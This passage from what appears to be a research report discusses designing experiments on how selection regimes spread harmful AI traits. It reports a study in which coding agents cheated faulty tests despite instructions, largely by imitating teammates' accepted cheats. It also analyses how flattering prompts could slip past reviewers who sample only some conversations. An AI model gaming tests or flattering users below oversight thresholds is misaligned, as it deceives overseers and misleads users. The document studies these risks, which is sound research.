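| Grid | 9 × 9 | 7 × 7 |
| Length | 60 turns | 40 turns |
| Food cost per turn | 2 units | 2 units |
| Attacks | 76 | 0 |
| Trades | 11 | 6 |
| Agents alive at the end | 3 of 16 | 12 of 19, including offspring |

The difference in attacks is weak evidence about the form of selection. The reproduction version ran only once, with a different program, a smaller grid and extra actions such as sending messages. Both versions took the same amount of food from agents, and agents died in both, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of death from that of unequal reproduction. A second survival run with the same food deduction produced 85 attacks, so chance probably doesn't explain why the reproduction version had none, but we can't tell which of the differences does.

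Pasichnyk also varied the food cost in the survival version. Trades peaked at 29 when the cost was 5 units, compared with 11 or 12 at 2 units and 8 at 7 units, where the agents died so fast that the game ended after 20 turns. Only the 2-unit setting had more than one run. Offspring in the reproduction version inherited attributes such as strength, but no strategies passed from game to game, so the results describe how one model responded to different situations. They support the claim that the form of competition can change agents' behaviour. This would be worth testing in a controlled experiment that uses the same grid, actions and food supply in both arms and varies only whether losers die or just leave fewer copies.

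### Developers who notice and respond

An experiment without an alert developer can show that a harmful trait can spread, but not how likely it is to spread in a company that has an alert developer. The experiment may even get the direction of selection wrong, as the mice with healthy immune systems suggest.

A developer's chance of stopping a harmful variant depends on how quickly the regime spreads it. A variant that starts with 1% of traffic and has a 1.2-fold advantage each week takes about 25 weeks to reach half. A developer who inspects the product every four weeks has six chances to stop it in that time, but may have none if a single winner-takes-all decision gives the variant all the traffic. The experiment should therefore reproduce the number of copying decisions between inspections, even if it compresses months into hours.

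An experiment should also limit what the developer can see. Giving the experiment's reviewer the hidden record of harm would make oversight look far better than it is. The reviewer should get what a real one gets, such as a small sample of conversations, summary statistics and occasional complaints.

### Spread without descent

All the features so far concern variants that pass traits to their own copies. AI agents that work together can also pick up behaviour from unrelated agents. In bacteria, a similar process called horizontal gene transfer is the main force behind the global spread of antibiotic resistance, according to Hernandez-Bird and Meirelles. Lenski's experiment excluded this process. In *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, he explains that his bacteria have no plasmids, which often carry genes between bacteria, and that all their variation comes from mutation. Excluding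 gene transfer made the causes of adaptation easier to trace, but it means the experiment can't show how fast a gene would spread between strains.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the equivalent among coding agents in 17 experiments. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. They were told not to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specifically to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

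In the main experiments, which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 4% cheated if the record contained only honest work and 94% if it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. The model's weights never changed, and the imitators did not descend from the cheater. Boudry's standard for evolved deception relies on lineage records, which would not show this kind of spread.

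Cheating also spreads far faster when agents learn it from one another than it does through ordinary selection. With a 1.2-fold advantage, a cheating variant would grow from 1% of the population to 1.2% in one round. In the same time, nearly a whole team could take up cheating after reading about one accepted cheat in a shared record. An experiment that isolates its agents will therefore badly underestimate the speed of change in a regime where agents read one another's work.

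Removing a cheater's descendants would not be enough to stop cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Honest warnings worked better when they came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the cheat had been accepted.

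Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was set to cheat. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The planted cheater can't account for all of this, because 11% of the 191 free agents in a network is 21 agents, and only six could see its code directly. In a separate test, Vaid found that seeing six honest teammates fail was enough to make 14% of agents cheat, which is another possible cause.

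Cheating faded once the examples disappeared. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Among fresh agents that received only written notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, 39% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% when the first agent had seen an empty record. The behaviour also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid considers it an open question whether accepted cheats would have lasting effects if they entered a shared memory or training data.

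Researchers can separate imitation from selection with a four-arm experiment. Agents either see a shared record or work in isolation, and the experimenter copies either the highest scorers or agents chosen at random. If cheating rises with a shared record even under random copying, imitation is enough to explain it. If it rises among isolated agents only when the highest scorers are copied, selection is responsible. An experiment modeling a consumer chatbot whose copies never see each other's conversations can leave out the shared record.

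### The case for minimal designs and the case for realism

Pilgrim and colleagues defend their simple market by arguing that a more realistic one might have taught them less, because they could not have told which feature caused what. They excluded communication and trade between agents to rule out strategy and collusion. Their argument for simplicity is strong for a study of whether an effect can occur. Simple runs also need less compute, which allows more replicates. The number of replicates matters more than the number of agents because agents in one run share ancestors, so Pilgrim and colleagues treated each run, rather than each agent, as one observation.

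The guppies and the tuberculosis bacteria are the best argument for realism. Leaving out a trade-off simplifies an experiment, but it also makes some traits less of a disadvantage than they are outside it. An experiment should reproduce a feature if that feature changes how well harmful variants do relative to their harmless competitors. It can leave out a slow website that drives away 5% of every variant's users, but it has to include a rule that lets injured users leave, because that rule affects harmful variants more.

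Researchers can combine the two approaches by starting with a minimal version and adding features one at a time. With seven features, this takes eight conditions, or 80 runs at ten runs each, while testing every combination would take 1,280 runs. With the smaller plan, researchers can miss features that work only together, such as a monthly inspection that is useful only if variants spread slowly, so they should also test the features most likely to interact in combination. Hernandez-Bird and Meirelles similarly recommend that researchers studying bacteria choose the system to suit the question and combine several systems.

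For the four regimes in this table, the features to keep are those most likely to change which variant wins.

| Regime | What to copy | What to simplify | What would transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B testing | Short tests, winner-takes-all decisions, realistic noise, earlier filters | Range of topics, user interface | Whether ratings favour a harmful trait among versions that developers would really consider |
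| Retention | Delay between advice and consequences, users who can leave, chance that they blame the chatbot | Calendar time, number of products | The conditions under which retention rewards or punishes the trait |
| Open-weight copying | Many selectors with different tastes, exact copies, visible popularity rankings, no recall | Model size, number of hosting sites | Whether a safeguard disappears through further training or through users' choices |
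| Self-funding | Running costs, price of a copy, risk of shutdown, loss of savings | Real currency and servers | Which strategies leave more copies at given prices, but not whether customers would pay those prices |

### A worked design for retention

Suppose researchers want to know whether selecting an assistant on 30-day retention increases false agreement. This is a claim about direction.

The experimenters begin with 20 system prompts for one model whose weights stay fixed. Product engineers write half of the prompts to bring users back, and they must write some of these to make the model both warm and candid. A language model rewords the engineers' prompts to produce the other half. Before the experiment proper, all the prompts go through a few rounds of selection for clear answers that follow the required format. Lenski and his colleague Albert Bennett took a similar precaution when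 they studied adaptation to temperature. They used bacteria that had already adapted to the laboratory, so that general adaptation to flasks would not hide the effect of temperature.

The selector is a large group of simulated users, each with a decision to make and a question whose correct answer the researchers know. A user's chance of returning depends on how pleasant the conversation was and on what happened afterwards. The crucial unknown is how many users with bad outcomes trace them to the assistant. Suppose a flattering prompt brings back 44% of users who don't blame it for anything, and a candid one brings back 40%. The flattering prompt gives bad advice to 20% of its users, and those who trace the result to the assistant never return. If v is the share of badly advised users who do so, the flattering prompt's retention is

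44% × (1 − 0.2v)

This equals 40% when v is about 45%. Retention favours the flatterer at lower values of v and the candid prompt at higher ones. Researchers don't know the real value of v, so they should run the experiment at several.

We can calculate which of two fixed prompts will win, but rewording will produce new ones. One might flatter only on questions where users never learn the answer, which would keep v low. Another might be both candid and pleasant. The experiment shows which of these appear and spread.

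With 100 simulated users per prompt, chance would move measured retention by about five points, more than the difference between the two prompts. A real test with 38,000 users has an error of about a quarter of a point. The researchers can approximate that error by averaging the simulated users' probabilities of returning, instead of randomly drawing whether each one returns, and then adding noise of the right size.

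After each round, the experimenters test the assistant under every prompt with a separate set of questions in which the user states a false belief, and record how often the assistant agrees. They never use this rate to choose prompts. They use a second set of questions, about situations such as a user in crisis, to look for rare but serious failures.

The experiment has four arms, with ten runs of 25 rounds each.

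| | No reviewer | Reviewer with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Copy prompts with the best retention | Effect of selection | Effect of selection under oversight |
| Copy prompts at random | Neutral condition | Effect of the veto alone |

All arms replace the same number of prompts per round and use the same instruction for rewording them. In the veto arms, a human reviewer reads 20 conversations from the most widely used prompt every fifth round and can return the population to its last approved state. If the model agrees falsely in 5% of that prompt's conversations, the sample has a 64% chance of including an example. At 1%, the chance is 18%. Selection may therefore favour prompts that produce flattery rarely enough for the reviewer to miss it.

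*Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* distinguishes a population's change from its ancestor from its difference from a control group. The second comparison, here with the neutral condition, is the important one because rewording could make prompts more agreeable in every arm. If the standard deviation of final averages across runs is eight points, ten runs per arm can reliably detect a difference of about 11 points. Detecting a smaller difference requires more runs, and adding questions to each run is not a substitute.

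| Result on the hidden measure | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| False agreement rises more under retention than under random copying | Retention favours it at that value of v |
| It rises equally in both | Rewording is the likely cause, and changing the success measure would not help |
| It rises at low v and falls at high v | Retention protects users only if enough of them discover bad advice |
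| It rises without a reviewer but not with one | A similar review could stop the trait at a similar pace |
| It keeps rising while vetoes become rarer | Prompts that pass review are spreading, whether or not they are safer |
| It does not change in any arm | There may be no effect, or the prompts may not vary enough for selection to work |

To interpret the last result, researchers need two more groups, one selected directly for false agreement and one selected directly against it. They need both because a trait may respond to selection in only one direction. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* reports this for body size in fish. If the prompts can become more agreeable but not less, a company can't expect to undo the damage just by reversing its selection rule.

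If false agreement rises, the researchers can restart each run from several saved rounds, as Blount did with the citrate-eating bacteria. Runs that become flattering from every starting point suggest steady pressure. If runs become flattering only when restarted from round 12 or later, something in that round's prompts made the change possible, and a developer would know what to look for.

The design doesn't measure speed in calendar time, because a laboratory round doesn't correspond to any company's release schedule. It also doesn't measure the real value of v. A company could estimate v by asking a random sample of current and former users, some months after they received advice, how it turned out and whether they blamed the assistant for a bad result. If the estimate were 10%, the experiment's results at high values of v would not reassure that company, even if they were the most encouraging.
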